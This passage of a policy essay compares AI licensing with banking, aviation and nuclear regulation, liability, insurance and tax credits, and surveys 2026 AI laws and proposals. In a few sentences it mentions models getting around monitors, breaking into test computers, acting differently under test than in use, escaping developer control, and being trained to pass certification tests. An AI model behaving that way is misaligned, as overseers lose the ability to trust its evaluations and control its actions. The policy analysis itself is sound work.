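Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, repeated the test on more than 100 banking groups from 1986 to 1994. They measured franchise value by comparing each group's market value with what its assets would cost to replace. For example, a bank worth $520 million with assets of $500 million has a franchise value of $20 million, or 4%. They measured risk by how much the share price varied from week to week. A group with a franchise value of 5% was about 18% less risky than a similar group with none. It held more capital and spread its loans across more kinds of borrower, but it did not lend less.

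These results might only reflect good management, which can make a bank both profitable and safe. Demsetz and colleagues partly dealt with this by looking at changes within the same group over time, which accounts for lasting differences in management but not for changes in it. The link remained nearly as strong.

A better test comes from nineteenth-century American banking. From the 1860s, anyone founding a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people needed twice as much capital as in a smaller town. When a census showed that a town had passed 6,000, new banks faced the higher requirement but existing ones did not. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) compares existing banks in towns that had just passed 6,000 with those in towns that had just missed it. There was no deposit insurance or central bank to complicate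 the comparison.

The protected banks were about five percentage points less likely to fail over the next ten years, a very large difference given that only about 4% of all the banks failed. They became more cautious even in towns where the number of banks stayed the same, so the threat of a new rival affected them as well as its arrival. But their lending grew 13 to 15 percentage points less over the decade, against average growth of 27%, and local farms and factories did worse. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2024), in *A comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth"*, reran the analysis and found that most of it held up, although some results depended on which towns and controls they included.

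However, Havránek and Žigraiová's *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that, on average, competition had almost no effect on stability. The studies defined competition and stability in different ways, which changed their results. Competition could also make banks safer by lowering interest rates on loans, because borrowers who owe less have less need to gamble.

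*Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) found that charter value restrained risk-taking by American banks strongly in the late 1980s but more weakly by 2003, even though charters had become more valuable. The paper attributes this to higher capital requirements and closer supervision, which had already reduced the temptation to take risks. A valuable licence therefore seems to help most where other controls are weak, as they are for AI in 2026. But the experience of the nineteenth-century towns suggests that if a government makes licences valuable by protecting developers from new rivals, it may make those developers more careful and leave customers with a worse service.

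Licence holders also learn to defend the protection their licences give them. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who ran the American communications regulator from 2013 to 2017, writes that licences to use the airwaves were meant to serve the public but came to protect the businesses that held them. Broadcasters got many of their original duties weakened or removed.

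### What happened when the examiners left

A charter restrains a bank only if somebody might notice the bank taking risks. In 1983 the office that supervised savings banks in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) reports that 37 of the 48 people in the office's supervision division resigned rather than move, leaving only two field supervisors for nearly 500 institutions.

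The rules stayed the same, and the move had nothing to do with the banks' condition, so this is close to an experiment. As a share of assets, risky property investments at the affected savings banks grew by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than at savings banks elsewhere. The affected banks' capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets, so modest losses on these investments could ruin them. Ordinary commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. Early in 1986 other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive inspections, and the extra risk-taking stopped. According to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left*, the study attributes about 24 additional failures to the gap in supervision, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the insurance fund.

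This may be the most useful banking result for designing an AI licence. The law, the charter and the penalty did not change, but the banks became reckless within months because nobody inspected them.

Examiners now work permanently inside the largest American banks. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for the banks, estimates that the very largest have hundreds of them, based partly on anecdotal evidence. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides, summarises research showing that examiners learn things that aren't in public data, and learn more when they are on site or close by.

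Examiners who work inside a bank can still miss problems if they don't understand its business. JPMorgan had resident examiners in 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion on complicated bets. Banking Exchange's *Beneath the resident examiner shift* argues that regulators lacked people who understood modern risk models, not that the examiners were compromised. Resident examiners can also become too friendly with the bank. Zacks' *OCC Stops Removal of In-House Examiners* reports that the agency that supervises national banks planned to move its examiners out of the banks' offices, but dropped the idea because of the cost and inconvenience. It relies partly on rotating them between banks instead.

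### Too important to close

Bank supervisors usually know which banks are in trouble. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) used confidential records of American examinations from 2000 to 2023 and found that supervisors' ratings predicted most failures within a year. Acting on that knowledge is harder. Federal examiners tend to be stricter than state ones, and some banks alternate between the two on a fixed schedule, so chance decided which of them had a strict examiner when the 2008 crisis began. The banks with strict examiners admitted more of their losses and paid out less to shareholders. If they failed, supervisors closed them about a year sooner and at a lower cost to the insurance fund. They also lent less during the crisis, when borrowers badly needed credit.

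Closing a very large bank could stop businesses from paying their staff and spread panic to other banks. A 1991 law lets the government protect even uninsured creditors if letting them lose money would seriously damage the economy. According to Furlong and Kwan, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, two-thirds of the deposit insurer's board and the Treasury secretary must all agree. They note that the law may have made it easier for investors to count on a rescue.

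The government used this power in March 2023 for Silicon Valley Bank, which was only the sixteenth largest bank in the country. The shareholders lost everything, but the depositors got all their money back. Supervisors had 31 open criticisms of the bank, about three times as many as for similar banks, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had been too slow to force improvements. Basil (2026), of the campaign group Better Markets, estimates that the bank failures that year cost more than $300 billion, including wider economic losses.

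The threat of losing a licence deters a company's owners as long as they expect to lose their investment, even if the government protects the customers. When an American bank fails, the insurer usually sells it to another bank, often over a weekend, so that customers can use their accounts on Monday. An AI regulator could require each developer to keep a plan for another company to take over its hospital and government customers. Officials could then withdraw a licence without cutting those customers off, and developers would have more reason to believe that officials might do so. The plan would work badly if officials withdrew the licence because the model itself was dangerous, since nobody should then be running it.

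### Which of these conditions does AI share?

Licensing has worked best where regulators could measure failure, products changed slowly, there were few companies to watch, and small accidents gave warning of big ones. Of the four industries, only aviation has all of these.

| | Medicines | Aviation | Nuclear power | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can regulators measure failure? | Yes, except for rare side effects | Yes, from crashes and near misses | Partly: they can count faults, but meltdowns are very rare | Late, because banks can hide losses |
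| How fast does the product change? | Hardly at all after approval | Slowly, with one design on sale for decades | Slowly, since reactors run for 40 years or more | A bank can become much riskier within months |
| How many companies are there? | Many | Two main makers of large jets | A few dozen American operators at most | Thousands in the United States |
| Are accidents small enough to learn from? | Usually | Yes, because one crash does not end the industry | Some are, such as Three Mile Island | Single failures are, but a general crisis is not |

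AI clearly resembles these other industries in having few companies. A regulator could put resident examiners in each of the five to ten American frontier developers for a fraction of what bank supervision costs. But the number of companies is small only for models that need enormous computing power. Wheeler points out that open models let people outside the licensed group do much of the same work, just as anyone with a laptop and a cheap transmitter can run a pirate radio station.

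Evaluators can measure some dangers by counting how often a model breaks into a test computer or gets around a monitor. But they can't run a trial to find out whether it would help a terrorist cause an epidemic, and the substitutes for such a trial are weak. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use, whereas a drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy.

AI differs most from the successful cases in how fast it changes. The lifetime of a leading model is shorter than the FDA's median review. Developers also alter models after testing them, by further training or by connecting them to new tools, and the MAX shows how dangerous that is when the safety assessment describes an earlier version. A licence would have to specify which changes require new tests, and inspectors would need to see the changes themselves, because the company's employees may not report them.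 Like a bank and unlike a drug, an AI developer can become much more dangerous while its licence stays the same, so continuous supervision suits it better than a single examination before launch.

AI has already had small accidents. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and revealed a good deal about how groups of agents behave. The AI industry could learn from it, as the nuclear industry did from Three Mile Island, if every developer were given the details. AI does not yet have an equivalent of aviation's independent investigators or its confidential reports of near misses, and a government could set up both without waiting for better tests of the models. They would help less with the worst dangers, because an engineered disease or a model that escaped for good might come without a smaller accident first. Officials also could not recall either one, as FDA inspectors did in 1937 when they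 collected the remaining bottles of the elixir.

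## Would liability, insurance or tax credits work better?

Governments have other ways to make a company care about harm to other people besides licensing. They could let developers release what they like and leave victims to sue afterwards. They could also make developers buy insurance, offer protection from lawsuits to those that pass a safety review, or reward safety work with tax credits and public contracts.

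### Lawsuits after the harm or rules before it

Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983, published 1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

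A developer usually knows more than an official about its own models and about which precautions are cheap. This favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that a regulator knows only the average danger and so sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the others. With five to ten frontier developers, though, a regulator could study each one. Officials may also know things that a developer doesn't, such as what terrorists are trying to build or what a rival's tests have found.

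Whether victims would sue depends on the harm. A hospital may be able to find out whose AI agent broke into its computers, but an epidemic would be much harder to trace. Investigators would have to find the culprit and show that a model's help had mattered. Under negligence, the victims would then have to prove that the developer had been careless, probably from the developer's own records. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that courts can make up for missed cases by raising damages. If a company pays for only one harm in four, damages of four times the harm restore its incentive to take care. But higher damages are more likely to exceed what the company can pay.

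Liability has a cost advantage over regulation because people go to court only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to examine safe models as well as dangerous ones. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that they cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. A regulator for a handful of developers would cost little compared with a catastrophe, although delaying useful models could cost a lot.

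### When the harm is bigger than the company

The main weakness of liability against a catastrophe is that the developer may be unable to pay for all the harm. Suppose a developer would lose $100 billion if it went bankrupt, counting its future profits as well as its assets, and a new safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard's yearly value to society is 0.5% of the harm a disaster would cause, but its value to the developer is at most $500 million, or 0.5% of the $100 billion it could lose.

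| Harm from the disaster | Yearly value of the safeguard to society | Yearly value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| $16 trillion | $80 billion | $500 million |

The largest figure is a 2020 estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers of what COVID-19 would cost the United States. If the safeguard costs $2 billion a year, society should want it for either of the trillion-dollar disasters, but the developer would lose money by buying it. The developer's incentive to buy it stops growing once the harm reaches $100 billion. If victims would win only half the time, the safeguard would be worth at most $250 million to the developer for either disaster.

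Losing its licence can't cost the company more than $100 billion either. The advantage of licensing is that the regulator can act on carelessness before a disaster. Going without the safeguard adds only half a percentage point to the chance of a ruinous lawsuit. If it adds five points to the chance of losing the licence, the company's expected loss is $5 billion a year, and the $2 billion safeguard is a good investment.

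Lawyers call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". Trout concluded that this wasn't the main problem with frontier developers, despite having expected it to be. Trout considered whether each developer could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could easily have paid. Some of the start-ups probably couldn't, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Those figures date from 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was about $2 billion a year. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had $131 billion available.

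Trout and Shavell are both right, but about different sizes of harm. The leading developers could pay for a harm of $20 billion, so liability can give them a full incentive to prevent it. Somewhere in the hundreds of billions, even some rich companies couldn't pay in full, and Shavell's argument starts to apply. It applies to all of them when the harm reaches many trillions. For a small company that publishes a powerful open-weight model, it might apply at $50 million.

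Even a company that can pay for an accident may not be careful. Trout doubts that Altman or Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Competition for customers and the founders' overconfidence seem to matter more, since managers who don't expect a disaster won't worry much about having to pay for one.

### The case for relying on the courts

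People who prefer liability alone can point out that it doesn't require anyone to define a safe model in advance or wait for permission to release one. An industry would also find it harder to influence hundreds of judges and juries than a single agency. Courts may act sooner than regulators too, which is the theme of *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*, a podcast recorded in November 2026 with the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey.

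Negligence law can even require more than an industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, an AI developer couldn't excuse a missing safeguard by showing that its rivals lacked it too. Kierans and colleagues argue that this is why voluntary safety standards already carry some legal weight.

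Shavell notes that research and development are difficult to include in a standard of reasonable care. A judge can ask whether a developer ran a well-known test, but can't easily decide how much alignment research would have been enough.

In a 2024 article on tort law, the law of compensation for harm, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way to deal with harms too large to compensate. When an AI system causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a model escapes and does $10 million of damage, but had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. The court would add $1 billion. This is the best answer I know for companies that can't pay, because it charges them for the risk while they still have money. But it works only if a small accident comes first and a court can estimate how bad it might have been.

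Amodei thinks liability is not enough by itself. In a passage of his November 2026 essay that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, he writes that regulation should come "in addition to" it. Companies would pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault, and obeying the rules would not protect them from lawsuits.

Shavell's model mostly supports this combination. The rule sets a minimum, and fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed it, so the rule can be less strict. In one example, companies could cause up to $100,000 of harm, and the best rule without liability requires each to spend $86 on care. If each company has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best rule falls to $70. If each has only $60,000 and the chance is 50%, it stays at $86, because the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any company exceed the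 minimum. The worst AI harms are closer to the second case, so keeping liability is no reason to relax the licence conditions that deal with them.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make developers pay every year for a remote danger. The law would require each developer to hold a policy that pays victims up to a set limit. The insurer could inspect developers, charge careless ones more, set conditions or refuse cover. Developers would pass some of the cost of premiums on to customers, while victims or taxpayers would bear the cost of any harm above the limit that the developer couldn't pay for.

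Insurance can also make a company less careful, as deposit insurance can with banks. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout finds that insurers are most likely to overcome it when they cover rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because competition and overconfidence weaken safety most for those risks. Existing policies also cover these harms least, and almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

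To set a fair price, an insurer needs to know how likely a disaster is, how much it would cost, and how far each precaution reduces the risk. Car insurers learn this from millions of accidents, but an AI insurer would have no past catastrophes to study and only a few developers to cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects some to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of about 6–10% of the limit, compared with 0.05–0.5% for ordinary cyberattack insurance. Insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million.

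If a developer could buy a $2 billion policy at an annual premium of 8%, it would pay $160 million a year. Better safeguards that brought the premium down to 5% would save it $60 million a year, provided the insurer could tell that they worked. The insurer would need much the same tests and access to models as a licensing regulator, so insurance doesn't avoid the problem of weak tests.

A large developer could get around a loosely written law by buying its policy from a "captive", an insurance company that it owns. Others could buy small policies that exclude every catastrophe. Trout would therefore apply the law only to the few developers at the frontier and require at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a financially strong insurer that isn't a captive. Since ordinary insurers would be reluctant to offer this cover, the government would encourage developers to form a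 mutual insurer, as nuclear operators did. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly.

The insurer may also find it cheaper to help its clients win lawsuits than to prevent harm. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covered the whole industry might want safety standards to stay low, because courts judge each company partly by what the others do. Trout prefers strict liability for this reason.

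Compensation does little good when the harm is irreversible, and nobody can insure against human extinction. In such cases, insurance could help only if the insurer's inspections and conditions prevented the harm. If a developer can't legally operate without insurance, the insurer's refusal to cover it stops it just as a regulator's refusal of a licence would. But an insurer that can lose at most $2 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $2 billion one.

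### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies from which developers could voluntarily seek certification. Developers that met a heightened standard of care would in return be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The protection would not cover accidents that customers had no part in, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

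Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing bodies could try out different standards and ways of checking compliance. These bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who may hesitate to share it directly because of competition law.

The developer pays for the extra precautions, and some victims of misuse lose the chance to claim against it. A developer that expects such claims to cost $100 million a year would spend up to that amount to get the protection, so the scheme works only as well as the threat of lawsuits. It gives the developer little extra reason to prevent a catastrophe that it couldn't pay for anyway. Once certified, the developer also has less reason to do more than the certificate requires. In Shavell's model, the incentive to do more than the rules require is the main benefit of liability.

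The case for legal protection is stronger where lawsuits might drive a valuable product off the market. In 1986 the United States limited lawsuits against makers of childhood vaccines, but it also set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate people injured by the vaccines. Ball's trade would be fairer to victims if it included a similar fund.

Developers could choose the most lenient certifier, and certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this. A certifier might find an irreversible danger before release, but a reckless developer could stay out of the scheme and give up the protection it offers.

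### Paying for safety

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes rewarding safety work with a tax credit instead of punishing carelessness, partly because he sees little political support in the United States for stricter rules. The credit would let a company subtract part of its spending on safety research from its tax bill. Arbel's model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a credit for work on rare diseases and led to hundreds of new treatments. He argues that these companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed how they spent additional money. The Act also gave each new drug seven years of protection from competition, so the credit can't explain the whole result.

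With a tax credit, taxpayers may pay for safety work that developers would have done anyway. If a developer already spends $1.2 billion a year on safety research, a 25% credit would cost taxpayers $300 million even if the developer did nothing new. A credit that covered only increases in spending would cost nothing at first, then $100 million if the developer raised its spending to $1.6 billion.

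A company could relabel ordinary research as safety work to claim a tax credit, just as it could to meet a spending quota. Arbel calls this the most serious objection and proposes audits. He also argues that companies already have such strong incentives to improve capabilities that they would have little reason to divert a modest safety subsidy. But a company doesn't need to divert anything, because it can claim the credit for research it was going to do anyway.

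Tax credits suit research that rivals can copy, because the company that pays for a new safety method gets only part of the benefit. Fear of lawsuits doesn't change that. Credits could be useful alongside a licence, especially for the research that a court or inspector would find hardest to demand.

Arbel also suggests rewarding buyers, for example with a 10% tax credit on AI services that meet a safety standard. Governments could lead by giving safer developers priority for contracts, as Arbel also proposes. Foreign developers that wanted American customers would have a reason to meet the standard too. But a developer could train a model to pass the certification tests, or sell a certified model while running a more dangerous one internally. Governments also have aims other than safety when they buy, as the American government's dispute with Anthropic showed.

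Rewards large enough to change a company's behaviour could be expensive. North and South each gain 19 a year by being careless, so a government would have to offer each of them more than that, or over 38 in total. This is far less than the 120 of harm they would otherwise cause, but a believable threat to withdraw a licence could have the same effect without the payments.

Unlike compensation, a reward can pay for precautions before an irreversible harm happens. But the company still decides whether to release the model. If it expects to earn more from a dangerous model than from the tax credits and contracts, it can give them up and release the model.

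## Which licence-like rules exist or are proposed?

As of December 2026, no American or European law requires frontier developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. China requires companies to get official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public, mainly so the state can control what the chatbot says. Several American proposals would let the government block a dangerous model, but they differ considerably in what officials would have to prove first.

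### Laws in force or about to take effect

| Where | Must a company get permission before release? | Who tests the model? | Who can stop it? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | The developer. Illinois adds independent audits of the company from 2028. | No official has the job of approving or refusing a release. | In California and New York, up to $1 million for a first violation |
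| European Union | No | The developer, though the European Commission can run its own evaluation | The Commission, after release | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| China | Yes, for services offered to the public | The developer, then officials | The internet regulator, before or after launch | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, as KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* explains, or within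 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Anthropic supported the bill because it relied on disclosure and left out the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

SB 53 turns one kind of voluntary promise into a legal duty, because the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. But the developer writes the framework and may loosen it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore let a company drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The fine may also discourage companies from making precise promises, since vague ones are harder to break.

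New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. Large developers must register with the state, but the state will not judge whether their models are safe enough to release.

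Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can find that a company is neglecting its own safety rules, which the published documents might not reveal. But the company can keep releasing models during the audit. Amodei classes all three state laws as transparency legislation, and none of them requires a licence.

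A maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue is about $17 billion a quarter, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Such a fine can hardly affect the decision of a developer that expects to gain billions from an early release. Disclosure may still change what a company does, because journalists, customers and courts can use what it publishes.

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, is a more serious threat. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue, if its revenue continued at the same rate for a year. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models that may pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth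 of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

A developer can release the model without waiting for the Commission's answer. Afterwards, the Commission can demand access to the model and evaluate it. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. A company can therefore enter the European market without permission but can later lose access to it, which gives the company some of the incentive that a licence would.

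### China's licence for chatbots

China requires a "filing" that works much like a deployment licence. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers nearly any popular chatbot, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, officials test the model themselves by asking it questions, and can send it back to the company for improvement. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

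In 2024, China's standards committee set out what the company should test. Reviewers take at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer. The second limit stops a company passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The committee's list of risks includes discrimination and breaches of privacy, but its first group concerns "core socialist values", such as not undermining the state.

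The Chinese system is some evidence that companies will do the work a regulator tests for when they can't launch without it, but it also shows the limits of that incentive. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all got an F for preparing for extreme risks, although their chatbots had been through this process. The grades may partly reflect how little the companies publish about safety. But if officials mostly ask about politics, studying whether a model could escape the company's control doesn't help a company get clearance. The measures also exclude research and internal use, so a Chinese developer doesn't need clearance to train a dangerous model or run it privately.

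### Bills in Congress

Most federal AI bills of 2026 would require audits and reports. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to take steps against catastrophic risks and disclose them, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year.

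The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Lawyers call this kind of federal override of state law preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, labour and civil society all opposed the draft. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

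In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's requirements as model descriptions, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. These are duties to disclose and submit to checks, so the bill would not create a licence either.

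The same week, after the break-in at Hugging Face, House members proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Three senators were meanwhile negotiating something stronger. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from people close to the talks. The draft would give developers of the most capable models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could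 block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

The senators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. By mid-September the senators had not published a text.

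The power to block a model in the reported Senate plan is weaker than a licence, because a model could go on sale unless an official objected in time, rather than having to wait for approval. If the agency had too few staff to examine a model, the release would go ahead, whereas a licence requirement would delay it. The dispute over testing matters because this difference would shrink if the law made developers submit their models for testing and wait for the result.

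### Anthropic's proposals in June and October

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the FAA regulates aircraft. A qualified outside body would have to test every model above a computing threshold for the four risks described earlier, which range from cyberattacks to automated AI research. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If a model's risks were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse its release. Because the testing would be compulsory, this plan is close to product approval, but it would not require permission to train a model. Amodei thought more aggressive rules might be necessary later, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

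A bill that Anthropic was privately circulating in Congress was much more cautious. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

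California's law uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define the risks that a developer must assess and report. Under Anthropic's draft, the government must show that harm on that scale is about to happen before it can stop anything.

This standard of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's own biology tests couldn't show whether its models were safe or dangerous. With results like those, the Commerce Department could hardly convince a judge that a disaster was imminent, so the model would go on sale. Under a licence, the model would have to wait until the company had enough evidence that it was safe.

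Even a successful case might cost the company little. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a court order would last 45 days. If North could sell nothing for that long, it would lose about 5, much less than the 19 it gains by being careless, so a single order would not make care profitable.

Under the draft bill, outside evaluators would check the companies' models. The evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the three subjects at the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Anthropic had supported. It would not override state laws on child safety and civil rights.

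Safety advocates objected strongly. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The government's action against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June supports this concern, because it came within three days of the model's launch, and under the draft the government would first have to win in court.

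Hashim also objected that evaluators could certify themselves, with no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

The company defended the bill as a set of "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). It also said the bill reflected proposals it had already made publicly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). This second claim is only partly convincing, because Amodei's June essay proposed letting the government act on unacceptable risks even if they were not imminent, and it included automated AI research among the dangers.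 Anthropic conceded that its wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised lawmakers to rewrite it.

Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration gives it a respectable reason for wanting a judge to check the government's decisions against a company. But requiring the government to give written reasons and allowing a quick appeal would also protect companies from political punishment, without making the government prove that a catastrophe is about to happen.

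### What Amodei asked for in November

Amodei's essay of 30 November went further than the leaked bill on all three disputed points: who tests, who can block a model, and what states may do. Amodei wants a law built on five principles, which would cover only companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
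2. Government agencies, or private testers that they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block both releases and training.
3. Embedded evaluators would check that the companies' safety practices worked as described.
4. Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. The government would stop companies from training or deploying models whose capabilities had passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

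Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, judges that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. An agency could stop a training run because the safeguards were inadequate, even if no disaster was imminent. A bill would have to settle whether the company must wait for the agency's approval or may begin unless the agency objects, and that would determine whether this is a true licence.

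In September Amodei had suggested two ways to slow the industry down: limiting the computing power for capabilities research, and setting thresholds like those in the fifth principle. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. A developer that finished its safety work early could move on to a more capable model, while a limit on computing power would hold back careful and careless companies equally. Thresholds have this advantage only if the tests are reliable.

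The fourth principle is a speed limit meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human guidance. A company would have to wait before using a model for research. Parekh, citing Reuters, puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The company wouldn't need anyone's approval when the wait ended, so this rule isn't a licence. It is easier to enforce than a safety standard, because an evaluator only has to check when the company began using the model for research.

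| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who would decide | On what proof | Is it a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | A release | The government, after an outside test | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Close to product approval |
| Senate draft, September | A release | The government, subject to challenge in court | Still under negotiation | No, but it includes a power to block |
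| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A release or continued use | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe | No |
| Amodei, November | A release or a training run | A qualified agency | Capabilities beyond a threshold without matching safeguards | Close to one, for training as well as release |

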